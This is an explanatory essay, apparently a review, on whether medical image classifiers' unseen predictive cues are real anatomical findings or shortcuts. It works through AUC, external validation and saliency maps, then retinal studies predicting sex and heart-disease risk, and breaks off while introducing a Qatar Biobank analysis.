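# Predictive features that humans cannot see: discovery or shortcut

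## What it means for a model to see what experts cannot

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled pictures how to label new ones. Nobody tells it what a cow looks like. During training it adjusts millions of internal numbers until its output matches the labels, and it can use any pattern in the pixels that helps. For cows, that pattern is often grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a commercial recognition service that correctly labels cows in an Alpine pasture but misses a cow on a beach. People catch this kind of mistake easily because they can see both the cow and the grass, and they know which one the word "cow" refers to.

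That check is often impossible with medical images. Some models predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and others predict race from a chest X-ray, though specialists who read these images every day can do neither. Nobody can look at the image and separate the relevant feature from the background, as they could with a cow standing on grass. The model may have picked up a fact about the human body that medicine had missed, or something about the camera, the clinic or the people who happened to go there. Its test score can be equally good in both cases.

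### Terms

A hidden cue is a pattern that a model uses to make predictions but that trained people cannot see in the same input. For example, if a model distinguishes women's retinas from men's by a pattern that no eye doctor can find, that pattern is a hidden cue, whatever causes it.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. Medicine needs a slightly wider definition, because some bad cues also work at other hospitals. Here, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the task is supposed to measure, so it may fail or mislead elsewhere. For example, doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest tube that shows up on the X-ray, and a model can learn to detect the tube. It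 will then miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so models that rely on cues of this sort may perform well at new sites and still be of little clinical use, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

A confounder is a third factor linked to both the input and the label, which makes one predict the other. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, imagines two hospitals, one with only Siemens scanners and the other with only Philips. More people smoke near the first, so certain lung nodules (small growths) are more common there. The hospital is the confounder, and it makes the scanner brand predict the type of nodule even though scanners don't cause nodules. Müller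 and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, diagram the general case, in which a confounder affects two attributes, both attributes affect the image, and a model that should learn one attribute can end up detecting the other.

A proxy is an attribute that the model detects in place of the target because the two correlate. Hip fractures happen mostly to old people, so a model can predict the "fracture" label fairly well by estimating age.

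Acquisition signals are traces that the machine, its settings, the patient's position or later processing leave in an image. For example, X-ray technicians place a small metal token at the edge of the picture to mark left and right, and how they do this varies slightly between hospitals.

Several of these terms can apply to the same cue. In Kooi's example, the look of a Siemens image is an acquisition signal. The hospital is the confounder that links that look to a type of nodule, and a model that uses the look to classify the nodule is taking a shortcut.

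### AUC, external validation and saliency maps

Studies in this field mostly report their results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The easiest way to understand it is to count pairs. Suppose a model scores six retinal photographs for "female". The three women get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three men get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one woman and one man:

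| | Man, 0.6 | Man, 0.3 | Man, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 0.9 | right order | right order | right order |
| Woman, 0.7 | right order | right order | right order |
| Woman, 0.4 | wrong order | right order | right order |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* gives the same rule as a formula. With P positive cases p and N negative cases n, and g for the model's score,

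AUC = (1 / PN) × Σⱼ Σₖ H(g(pⱼ) − g(nₖ)),

where H is 1 if the difference is above zero, 0.5 if it is zero and 0 if it is below.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six by 100 would leave it at 0.89, so it is not the share of patients the model gets right. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful, because the AUC ignores the consequences of each kind of error.

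It also leaves out how the model arrived at its order. Suppose hospital A contributes chest X-rays from two pneumonia patients and one healthy patient, and hospital B from one pneumonia patient and two healthy ones. A program could ignore the lungs and give every X-ray from A a score of 1 and every X-ray from B a score of 0. Of the nine pairs of one pneumonia patient and one healthy patient, it would rank four correctly, tie four and get one wrong. Ties count half, so its AUC would be (4 + 2)/9, or 0.67, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Real data can be far more lopsided. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 this way when the pneumonia rate was 34 percent at one hospital system and 1 percent at another.

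Researchers usually test a model on a random sample of their own images that they held back from training. This catches a model that has memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass they stand on, because the held-back images contain the same shortcut. External validation tests the model on data from an institution or population that had no part in its training. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

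Still, a model can score well at another hospital while relying on a shortcut, as the chest tubes show. The AUC can also fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as when the new hospital's patients resemble one another more closely and are therefore harder to rank. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) treat any single external test as evidence about one place and time, since patients, equipment and medical practice differ between places and change over time.

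A saliency map is a picture marking which parts of an image most affected a model's output, usually with patches of bright colour laid over the original. It works best when the cue is in one spot, like the metal token. It shows the cue's location but doesn't identify the cue. A bright patch over a blood vessel could mean the model uses the vessel's width, its colour, or the way the camera's flash falls on that part of the eye. Other cues are spread across the image. When Zech and colleagues mapped which regions of a film identified its hospital, almost three quarters of the regions in a typical image were each enough on their own.

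### Where a surprising prediction can come from

When nobody knows how a model predicts something from an image, there are at least six possible explanations, and several may apply at once.

- The body itself may differ. Perhaps male and female retinas really are built differently in some way that no textbook records. This is what people usually have in mind when they speak of a discovery.
- A correlated attribute such as age may do the work. If the women in a dataset are older than the men on average, a model that estimates age will beat chance at sex.
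- The mix of diseases may differ between the groups. People who come to a clinic are not a random sample of the public, and if the men there more often have diabetes, signs of diabetes predict "male". Disease can also leave its mark indirectly: Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, mention brain scans that the tremor of Parkinson's disease has blurred.
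- The machine and its settings leave traces. These can be very easy for a model to pick up, as Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, where a model could tell scanner models apart from hip X-rays with an AUC of 1.00.
- The hospital has its own routines. It decides who gets an X-ray in bed and who walks to the radiology department, how urgent the order is, and how the archive compresses and stores the file.
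- The labels may come from different procedures. One hospital may count a film as "pneumonia" whenever the radiologist's report mentions it as a possibility, and another only when the report is definite. A model that recognises the hospital then predicts part of the label even if the patients are the same.

The last three would vanish if every patient went through the same machine, the same routine and the same labelling. The second and third would remain, since age and disease are also in the body. A model that uses them has found something real about the patient, but not what the model is named for detecting. In practice the sources are hard to separate. Badgeley's team could also predict from the pixels, with an AUC of 0.79, whether a doctor had marked the X-ray order as a priority. Bones don't show this, so the information presumably comes from some mix of which scanner the patient went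 to, how ill the patient was and how the patient lay.

### What the experts' failure is evidence for

The fact that specialists cannot see the cue does not show whether the model has found a real anatomical difference or is using a signal from how the images were acquired. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, and the specialists would probably fail about equally often under both. Real anatomical differences can be too faint or too spread out for the eye, and eye doctors have never had a reason to practise telling sex from a retina, since the patient is sitting in front of them. Acquisition signals can be just as hard to see; Geirhos and colleagues mention fine-grained patterns that networks use and that people can barely see. At most, the specialists' failure makes a large and obvious anatomical sign unlikely.

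Failing to notice a feature is also different from being unable to see it. In the X-rays that Zech's group used, one department's films were archived with black and white reversed, and the researchers discovered this only after going through images by hand.

Some definitions of a bad cue assume that a person can see it. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) describes a confounding feature as one that "a person would clearly rule out". That definition works for a metal token but can't be applied to a hidden cue. A related standard is that models should use only the correlations a human would use. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) found this standard in 53 of the 287 papers it reviewed. The standard would rule out every hidden cue in advance, which is hard to reconcile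 with the wish, common in medicine, for systems that do better than people.

When experts cannot see a feature, the evidence for it has to come from something other than looking. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint, without having to smell it themselves, because the ability disappeared once they controlled for odour.

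### Four questions

For a hidden cue, the equivalent of controlling for odour comes down to four questions:

1. Does the prediction hold on data from elsewhere?
2. Does it come from the person or from the recording?
3. Is it the named attribute or a proxy?
4. May this task rely on it?

External validation bears on the first, within the limits above. To separate the person from the recording, researchers need to keep one of them constant, for instance by photographing the same patients with two cameras or by comparing only images from the same machine. Proxies need a similar check. If the model might be relying on age, researchers can compare women and men of the same ages and see whether it still tells them apart. But matching removes only the factors that researchers thought of and recorded. Badgeley's fracture model kept nearly all of its performance when the researchers matched patients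 on age and sex, and dropped to chance only once they had also matched symptoms, scanners and other details of hospital routine.

The fourth question depends on what the prediction is for, and no accuracy figure can settle it. In Bell and Wang's example, the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon's phase, so the size of the tide predicts how bright the night will be. A statistician would call that correlation spurious because neither causes the other, but it could still work well for a forecast. Badgeley and colleagues describe a medical counterpart. A program that makes the diagnosis alone can gain from detecting the patient's age in a hip X-ray, but the same program can mislead a radiologist who already knows the age and treats the score as new evidence from the bone. Suppose old age triples the odds of a fracture, and a high score reflects only old age. The radiologist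 multiplies the odds by three for the age and by three again for the score, which gives nine times the odds when the correct figure is three. The program's AUC is the same in both uses. Some cues are accurate nearly everywhere and still unwelcome. An image generator that draws a woman for "nurse" and a man for "CEO" matches the statistics of both jobs, and whether that is a fault depends on whether anyone asked for a picture of the workforce as it is.

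## Sex from photographs of the retina

A fundus photograph, taken through the pupil, shows the retina as an orange-red field with a few landmarks. A pale spot, the optic disc, marks where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Arteries and veins spread out from the disc and curve around the macula, a darker patch that people use for reading and recognising faces. The fovea, in the middle of the macula, is the point of sharpest sight. Eye doctors check these landmarks for damage from diabetes, high blood pressure or glaucoma. Until 2017 they knew of nothing in the picture that indicated the patient's sex.

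*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) described a model that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. The team, at Google, was interested in heart disease, and sex was one of several risk factors they tried to predict. They trained the model on almost 1.8 million photographs from 284,335 people. About 48,000 were volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 236,000 were patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The team averaged the outputs of ten networks and tested them on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups.

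Both test sets came from the same two organisations as the training data, so this was not external validation, although Poplin and colleagues call the sets independent and nobody in them had contributed training images. A quirk of one camera is unlikely to explain a score of 0.97 in both groups, because the groups differed in both population and equipment. The UK Biobank volunteers were mostly white and mostly free of diabetes, and were all photographed with one model of camera, while the EyePACS patients were mostly Hispanic and mostly diabetic, and their clinics used several makes. Still, a network trained on both collections could learn a separate shortcut for each.

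### The eye or the recording

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, tested a model on photographs from a second source. They were clinicians who wrote no code and instead uploaded 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. On UK Biobank photographs from a later period, the model had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5 percent correctly. On 252 photographs from Moorfields, an eye hospital in London, it classified 78.6 percent correctly. This external test was fairly easy because both cameras were Topcon models and both groups lived in Britain. The data were anonymous, so the team also could not rule out that some people were in both groups.

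Most of the drop in accuracy came from diseased eyes. The model identified sex correctly in 85.4 percent of the Moorfields photographs without disease at the fovea and 69.4 percent of those with it. Neither age nor the mix of sexes explained the gap, and Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea matters to the prediction. But an eye with a damaged fovea may well have damage elsewhere, and the model had trained mostly on healthy eyes, so it might have done worse on any unusual picture.

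One photograph in the UK Biobank test set belonged to a person whose recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the model predicted the genetic sex. The model was right 86.5 percent of the time, so if its cue depends on the body, it had about an 86.5 percent chance of giving this answer. If the cue depends on something about how people live, such as make-up, the chance was about 13.5 percent. The case therefore favours a bodily cue by roughly six to one, assuming the recorded sex was correct. If it was a clerical error, both explanations predict the same answer and the case doesn't help distinguish them.

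*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists explanations that the team's ophthalmologist colleagues had offered for Poplin's result. They included the thickness of the optic nerve, the geometry of the vessels, eyelashes and, half-jokingly, traces of mascara. Another was that each cell in a woman's body switches off one of its two X chromosomes, which might leave a fine mosaic among the light-sensing cells. Dieck's team trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, reaching 82.9 percent accuracy, and tested it on 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome and therefore no mosaic. The network classified 33 of the photographs as female. This is strong evidence against the mosaic explanation, but it doesn't rule out mascara, since people with Turner syndrome usually live as women.

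The hospital shortcut that contributed so much to the pneumonia X-ray results can contribute little here, because it would need sites that see almost only men or almost only women. Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, report on a study that drew its participants from population registers by age and sex and examined them at 18 centres, all with the same model of camera. Seven standard networks reached AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92 for sex. Since men and women were examined at the same centres with the same equipment, the centre and the camera carry almost no information about sex.

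A model could still pick up sex from aspects of the recording that vary with the person, such as eyelashes, head position or pupil width. Pupil width seems an unlikely source. In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) used photographs of almost 10,000 adults in Singapore, taken with one camera model after drops had widened their pupils, and still got an AUC of 0.94 per person. Their model also worked within each of the three ethnic groups, with AUCs on disc-centred photographs of 0.91 for Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants, so it was not just detecting ethnicity.

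Some of the better evidence for anatomy comes from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to measure the retina's layers in depth. A tint in a camera's colours cannot explain predictions made from OCT. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021), models predicted sex in a mixed group of hospital patients with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from OCT volumes.

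Korot and colleagues also ran the model on 714 UK Biobank photographs they had excluded because specialists could not see the vessels, macula and disc well enough. It identified sex correctly in 77.0 percent of them. They suggest that the model picks up differences in brightness too subtle for people to see. It could be using a faint difference across the whole retina or something outside the retina, which networks trained on retinal images do respond to. For *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), an ophthalmologist reviewed 19 internal features of one such network and rejected six. An automated check had already flagged four of the six as responses to the image's border or quality. All 19 features concerned eye diseases or age, so it remains unclear whether models use anything outside the retina to predict sex.

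### Where in the picture

Poplin's team tried to locate the cue with soft attention, a technique in which a network learns how much weight to give each region of an image. Researchers can draw these weights over the photograph as a heat map. To make the maps, the team trained a separate, smaller network for each attribute instead of using the networks that scored 0.97. It describes the smaller networks as less powerful. Three ophthalmologists then looked at 100 maps per attribute in shuffled order, without knowing which attribute each map was for. For sex, they agreed that 78 percent of the maps highlighted the optic disc, 71 percent highlighted the vessels and 50 percent highlighted nothing specific.

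The disc does seem to matter more for sex than for other attributes, since for systolic blood pressure the doctors marked the vessels in 98 percent of maps and the disc in only 14 percent. But a weaker network may depend on a coarser cue than a stronger one, in which case its map doesn't show what the stronger network uses. Korot's maps have a similar weakness, since they came from a slimmed-down version of the model. "Disc and vessels" also covers much of what an eye doctor would point to in any fundus photograph. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, call information about location alone superficial. With most tasks a doctor can look at the highlighted spot and guess what the network is using, but a doctor who looks at the disc sees nothing there that indicates sex.

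Covering part of the picture is a more direct test because it measures the effect on the model's output. Dieck and colleagues moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the score changed. The area around the disc mattered strongly in 80 percent of them and the centre of the macula in about half. They then drew boxes by hand around the fovea and the disc in 15,000 photographs to check whether men and women differed in the size of either or in the distance between them. The two groups largely overlapped, so the team still could not say what in the macula was affecting the score.

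Betzler's heat maps also highlighted the disc, so the team tested the model on 649 photographs in which the disc was out of the frame. The AUC was 0.69, well above chance, which shows that some of the information lies outside the disc. It was also well below the 0.87 for all images, but photographs without the disc also lack the thickest vessels, so the drop cannot be attributed to the disc alone.

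Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021) used a network that produces its own map of the evidence. In *Interpretable Gender Classification from Retinal Fundus Images Using BagNets*, the network scores small patches of the photograph one at a time for "male" or "female" and averages the scores. It cannot measure the distance from disc to fovea or follow a vessel across the retina, because no patch contains both ends. It performed as well as Inception-v3, the type of network Poplin had used, so much of the cue must be local: a texture, a colour, an edge or a short piece of vessel. According to Delavari and colleagues, the disc gave most of the evidence for men and the macula most of the evidence for women, but the features remained unknown.

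### Measuring men's and women's eyes

In 2020, Takehiro Yamashita's group at Kagoshima University tried to predict sex from features that eye doctors already understood. They took about 40 measurements from retinal photographs of 111 young adults, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the disc and the colour around it, and combined them in a simple statistical formula. The formula scored 77.9 percent. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* gives this figure as an AUC, but elsewhere the group calls it accuracy. In women the disc was more oval, the upper artery ran closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc reflected more green and blue.

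Delavari and colleagues object that the group tested all these measurements on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 40 tests would produce about two "differences" by chance even if no real ones existed. The objection is fair for any single measurement but weaker for the overall score, because the group predicted the sex for each eye with a formula fitted only to the other eyes. A later study repeated the analysis with 42 measurements on adults over 40 from the Japanese island of Kumejima. The formula was right for 80.4 percent of them, and the three main differences were in the same direction as before.

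Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, tested whether these measurements simply reflect body size in 1,653 people from Kumejima. The formula's output runs from 0 for a typically male retina to 1 for a typically female one. Across everyone, it had a correlation of −0.40 with height, so taller people tended to have more "male" retinas. But men are taller than women on average, so this correlation would appear even if height had no connection with the retina. The correlation was 0.01 among men alone and −0.04 among women alone, so height is not the cue, at least for this formula. Eyeball length was still weakly correlated with the output within each sex, at −0.12 and −0.13, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation.

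### Five features drawn from a model

The Kagoshima measurements came from medical knowledge, and nobody knows whether a neural network uses them. Delavari's team at the University of British Columbia wanted to extract the features from a model instead.

They trained a standard network on retinal photographs from a public collection called ODIR and from Vancouver General Hospital. They left out diseased eyes so that the model could not use illnesses more common in one sex. On held-out images, the AUC was 0.658 for ODIR and 0.728 for Vancouver. A control network trained on shuffled labels scored 0.480 and 0.422, which gives an idea of how far a score can differ from 0.5 by chance in sets of this size.

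Next the team made pictures of what the model responds to. Saliency maps highlighted the disc, the vessels and to some extent the fovea. A second technique changed a photograph's pixels to push the model's output towards "male" or "female". Pushing it towards "male" added thick tubes resembling vessels and sharpened the edge of the disc, while pushing it towards "female" made the disc fade. The team used these pictures as a source of ideas, not as explanations, and wrote down 14 ideas that they could measure, such as a larger disc in men, a darker ring around it, or more branches in the vessels.

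They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and carried nine forward. (Their results table has ten below the usual significance threshold, but the tenth, vessel coverage in the macula, is missing from the retest.) They then tested the nine on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests, and five were still significant. The table gives the effect sizes, which are the difference between the male and female averages divided by the typical spread within each sex.

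| Measurement | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Vessel nodes (branching and end points) | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Size of the disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| Vessel coverage, whole picture | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
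| Vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | no |
| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | no |

Every effect was smaller in the second set, and most were much smaller. This is normal when researchers pick the largest differences from a small sample, since some of those differences are large by chance. The team had included the second set for this reason. If they had used only the first, they would have reported that men have far more branches in their retinal vessels than women.

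An effect size can be converted into an AUC. If a measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the effect size and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The first estimate for vessel branches, 1.07, corresponds to an AUC of 0.78. The second, 0.27, corresponds to 0.58: a random man has more branches than a random woman 58 times out of 100. An AUC of 0.97 would take an effect size of 2.66. If the five surviving features were unrelated to one another, their combined effect size would be

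√(0.27² + 0.30² + 0.21² + 0.19² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.55,

for an AUC of about 0.65. Since branches, nodes and total length largely measure the same thing, the real figure is probably lower.

Men and women in the two test sets did not differ in age, but the databases did not record ethnicity, and the team had no measurements of eye length. They scaled the size of the disc by its distance from the fovea, but the numbers of nodes and branches are unscaled counts, which eye length could affect. A camera takes in a fixed angle, so it covers more retina in a longer eye. On Kumejima the average eye was 23.71 millimetres long in men and 23.28 in women. By a rough calculation, a photograph of the average man's eye would then show about 4 percent more retina than one of the average woman's. The men in Delavari's study had 5 percent more branches than the women. If eye length explains this, the difference in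 the photographs is real, but it reflects men's slightly longer eyes, which doctors already knew about, rather than more branching in their vessels.

The German data add to the doubt about the vessels. Roa and colleagues measured vessel density in more than 28,000 photographs and found it slightly higher in women. They measured it in a ring around the disc and did not correct for eye length either, so both results may be right. But the vessel finding needs repeating in a dataset that includes eye length.

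In a follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), the team controlled for more factors by matching male and female patients with diabetic eye disease on age, ethnicity, severity and long-term blood sugar. Their models still reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75, so differences in these four factors cannot fully explain how the models predicted sex. The study used only about 2,000 training images, so it could not show how much of an AUC like Poplin's would remain after the same matching.

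### Teaching people to do it

The 2023 study ended with a teachability test, which measures whether people can do a task after a model's cue is described to them. First, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images each saw 100 pairs of photographs, showing one man's and one woman's retinas, and had to pick the man's. Both groups got about 52 percent right, which was not distinguishable from guessing. Participants then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation of the features, including examples, and 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown after each. Both groups got about 66 percent right on another 100 pairs without feedback.

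The AUC measures how often the model would pick the man from a pair of photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, so people's 66 percent is directly comparable to the model's 0.66 to 0.73. After a 15-minute lesson inspired by the network, people did nearly as well as the network itself.

This is solid evidence that the photographs contain a sex difference that people can see once they know what to look for. The specialists failed beforehand at least partly because they didn't know where to look. Their years of reading retinas gave them no advantage over beginners, either before or after they learned what to look for. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study on sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job reputed to need long experience. Beginners in that study matched the professionals soon after someone told them which feature to check.

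It is less clear what taught them. The 50 practice pairs came with answers, and people can learn from answers alone. A third group that practised with feedback but heard nothing about vessels or rings would have separated the effect of the practice from that of the presentation, but the study had none. The 66 percent that people reached by eye also looks a little high next to the rough estimate of 0.65 for all five features measured perfectly by computer. Perhaps the practice taught people something the presentation did not cover.

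The test also doesn't show that people and the model use the same cue. Delavari and colleagues write that the similar scores are consistent with people having learned everything the model knew, but the scores could also be similar if people and the model used different cues. Suppose one judge uses only the vessels, another uses only the ring around the disc, and each is right 66 percent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would give different answers on about 45 of every 100 pairs. To find out whether people share the model's cue, researchers could check whether people and the model get the same pairs wrong, or edit the vessels in a photograph and see whether both change their answers.

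Dieck's group compared people with the network through an online quiz, which taught participants to use the angle between two veins on the nose side of the optic disc. The 210 participants averaged 54 percent after training, and the best reached around 70. People and the network were most confident about different images, which suggests that the people had not learned the network's method.

### The remaining gap

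People may have learned all of Delavari's model, but the model is weak. Delavari and colleagues attribute its modest score to the small training set, and their five features may be the part of the cue that is easiest to learn from a few thousand pictures. The networks that score 0.93 or 0.97 must be using more than these five. Ipek Oruç, the senior researcher, also concludes in an article from the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute that there must be more differences to discover, since trained people are still far from perfect.

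Generated images may help to find these features. A counterfactual image is a copy of a real one, altered as slightly and realistically as possible to change a classifier's answer. The method is similar to the pixel manipulation that gave Delavari's team their ideas, but more careful. Google's researchers used it in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023). They trained a classifier, used it to guide the training of an image generator, extracted the visual attributes that most affected the classifier, and showed these to a panel of experts. For sex, the attribute they list is in the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina.

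A cue from the choroid would fit some of the other evidence. The choroid shows through the retina and affects its colour, and both the Kagoshima group and Delavari's team found that the area around the disc differs in colour or brightness between men and women. A network that sees only small patches could also detect a colour difference. But colour can't be the whole answer, because Dieck's team evened out the colours in their photographs and their network still reached 82.9 percent. Colour is also the property most affected by the camera's settings and a person's pigmentation, so a choroid cue needs testing with one camera and within one ethnic group.

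Later work has extended the method without settling which features the networks use. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* generates OCT scans that show how a person's retina might look at another age or as the other sex, while keeping brightness and contrast fixed. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, from 2025, uses newer generators to produce more realistic counterfactual retinas, but for eye diseases, not sex. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, from March 2026, the Kagoshima group still described the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

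The evidence from Germany, Singapore and the OCT scans makes it unlikely that a site or camera shortcut explains most of the prediction. The prediction probably relies on real differences between male and female eyes. The discovery is incomplete because the differences identified so far are small, and one of them may turn out to be the length of the eyeball.

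## Heart disease risk from photographs of the retina

Poplin and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a person would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years of the photograph.

Predicting heart disease risk from the retina has more medical background than predicting sex from it. Doctors can see small arteries and veins in the retina without surgery, and researchers had measured these vessels in photographs for years. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, summarise studies in which people with narrower retinal arteries and wider veins more often developed high blood pressure or had a stroke. But eye doctors don't forecast heart attacks from a normal-looking photograph.

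Researchers can check a prediction about a future event, such as a heart attack, even if no person can see the cue behind it. They run the model on old photographs from a health study and compare its scores with later hospital and death records. If the people with high scores had more heart attacks, the score is useful for ranking similar people by risk, whatever cue it relies on.

A correct prediction does not show which feature of the photograph the model used. For example, frail people might hold their heads less steadily, which would slightly blur their photographs. A model that measured blur would then correctly predict some deaths without using any information about blood vessels, and it might stop working when the clinic bought a faster camera. Comparing predictions with what later happened to patients therefore shows whether a score works in that population, but not why it works or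 whether it would work elsewhere.

### What the photographs predicted

Poplin's team first predicted known risk factors. For measurements such as blood pressure, they reported R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than predicting the average for everyone, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

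The model predicted age best. In UK Biobank it was off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for always guessing the average age, and R² was 0.74. For systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, R² was 0.36. The predictions rose with actual pressure up to about 150 and then levelled off, so they were least informative about people with the highest pressure. The AUC for smoking was 0.71. Body mass index (R² 0.13) and long-term blood sugar (R² 0.09) were much harder to predict.

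Only UK Biobank had records of later cardiovascular events, and its volunteers were fairly healthy. The test group had 150 events within five years, and 105 after the team excluded people who had already had one before the photograph. These are the AUCs for predicting them:

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Body mass index | 0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
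| Sex | 0.57 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Smoking | 0.55 | 0.52–0.59 |
| These five together | 0.72 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Photograph | 0.70 | 0.65–0.74 |
| Photograph and the five factors | 0.73 | 0.69–0.77 |
| SCORE, a European risk calculator | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Photograph and SCORE | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |

The photograph's 0.70 is only slightly above the 0.66 for age, which a clinic can learn by asking the patient. The intervals overlap widely, but this doesn't prove that the two are equally good, because both were tested on the same people and the difference between them is less uncertain than either figure alone. Still, 105 events are too few to tell apart two predictors this close together.

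A model that reads age and sex from the eye can predict heart disease without detecting anything new about the heart. A rough calculation shows how far this could take it. By the conversion given earlier for the retinal vessels, an AUC of 0.66 for age corresponds to an effect size of 0.58. Age estimated from a photograph is a blurred version of real age, which shrinks the effect size by the square root of R²:

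0.58 × √0.74 ≈ 0.50,

for an AUC of 0.64. Sex, which the model predicts almost perfectly, would raise this to about 0.65. Rough estimates of blood pressure, smoking and weight could supply much of the remaining distance to 0.70.

The combined rows of the table fit this explanation. Adding the photograph to the five factors raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.73, and adding it to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72. The SCORE comparison even slightly favored the photograph, because SCORE was calculated without cholesterol, which it normally uses. UK Biobank's cholesterol measurements were not yet available.

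### Measuring incremental value

Incremental value is how much a prediction improves on what doctors already know. Comparing two AUCs side by side cannot show it. If a retinal score and a risk calculator both have an AUC of 0.70, the retinal score may be a copy of the calculator, in which case it adds nothing, or it may contain entirely separate information. For two equally good scores that follow bell curves, the best combination has

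AUC = Φ(d / √(1 + r)),

where d is the effect size of each score and r is the correlation between them among people with the same outcome. An AUC of 0.70 means that d is 0.74. With r at 1, the combination stays at 0.70. With r at 0, it reaches 0.77.

The most direct measure of a new score's incremental value is the change in AUC when researchers add it to the old score. When a study follows some people for longer than others, researchers use the C-statistic instead, which is roughly the chance that, of two people, the one with the higher score has the event first.

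Many studies also report an adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events between people who differ by one step in the new score but have the same value on the old one. A ratio reliably above 1 means the new score contains some extra information, but in a large study the amount can be too small to change anyone's treatment.

A third measure, net reclassification improvement, counts how often the new score raises the predicted risk of people who later had an event and lowers it for people who didn't. In its continuous version, an increase from 7.0 to 7.1 percent counts as much as an increase from 7 to 12 percent.

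All three depend on the baseline. A calculator combines age, blood pressure and other factors using fixed weights, which may suit a particular population badly. A retinal model trained on local patients could then improve on the calculator just by giving age a better weight. To rule this out, researchers need to refit the calculator's weights on the same patients before adding the photograph.

### Age and sex behind other predictions

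Gerrits and colleagues examined how much of such predictions comes from age and sex. They used 12,000 photographs of 3,000 people from Qatar Biobank, all taken with one type of camera at one site, and trained networks to predict many measurements. They then tested how well a simple formula could predict each measurement from age and sex alone.

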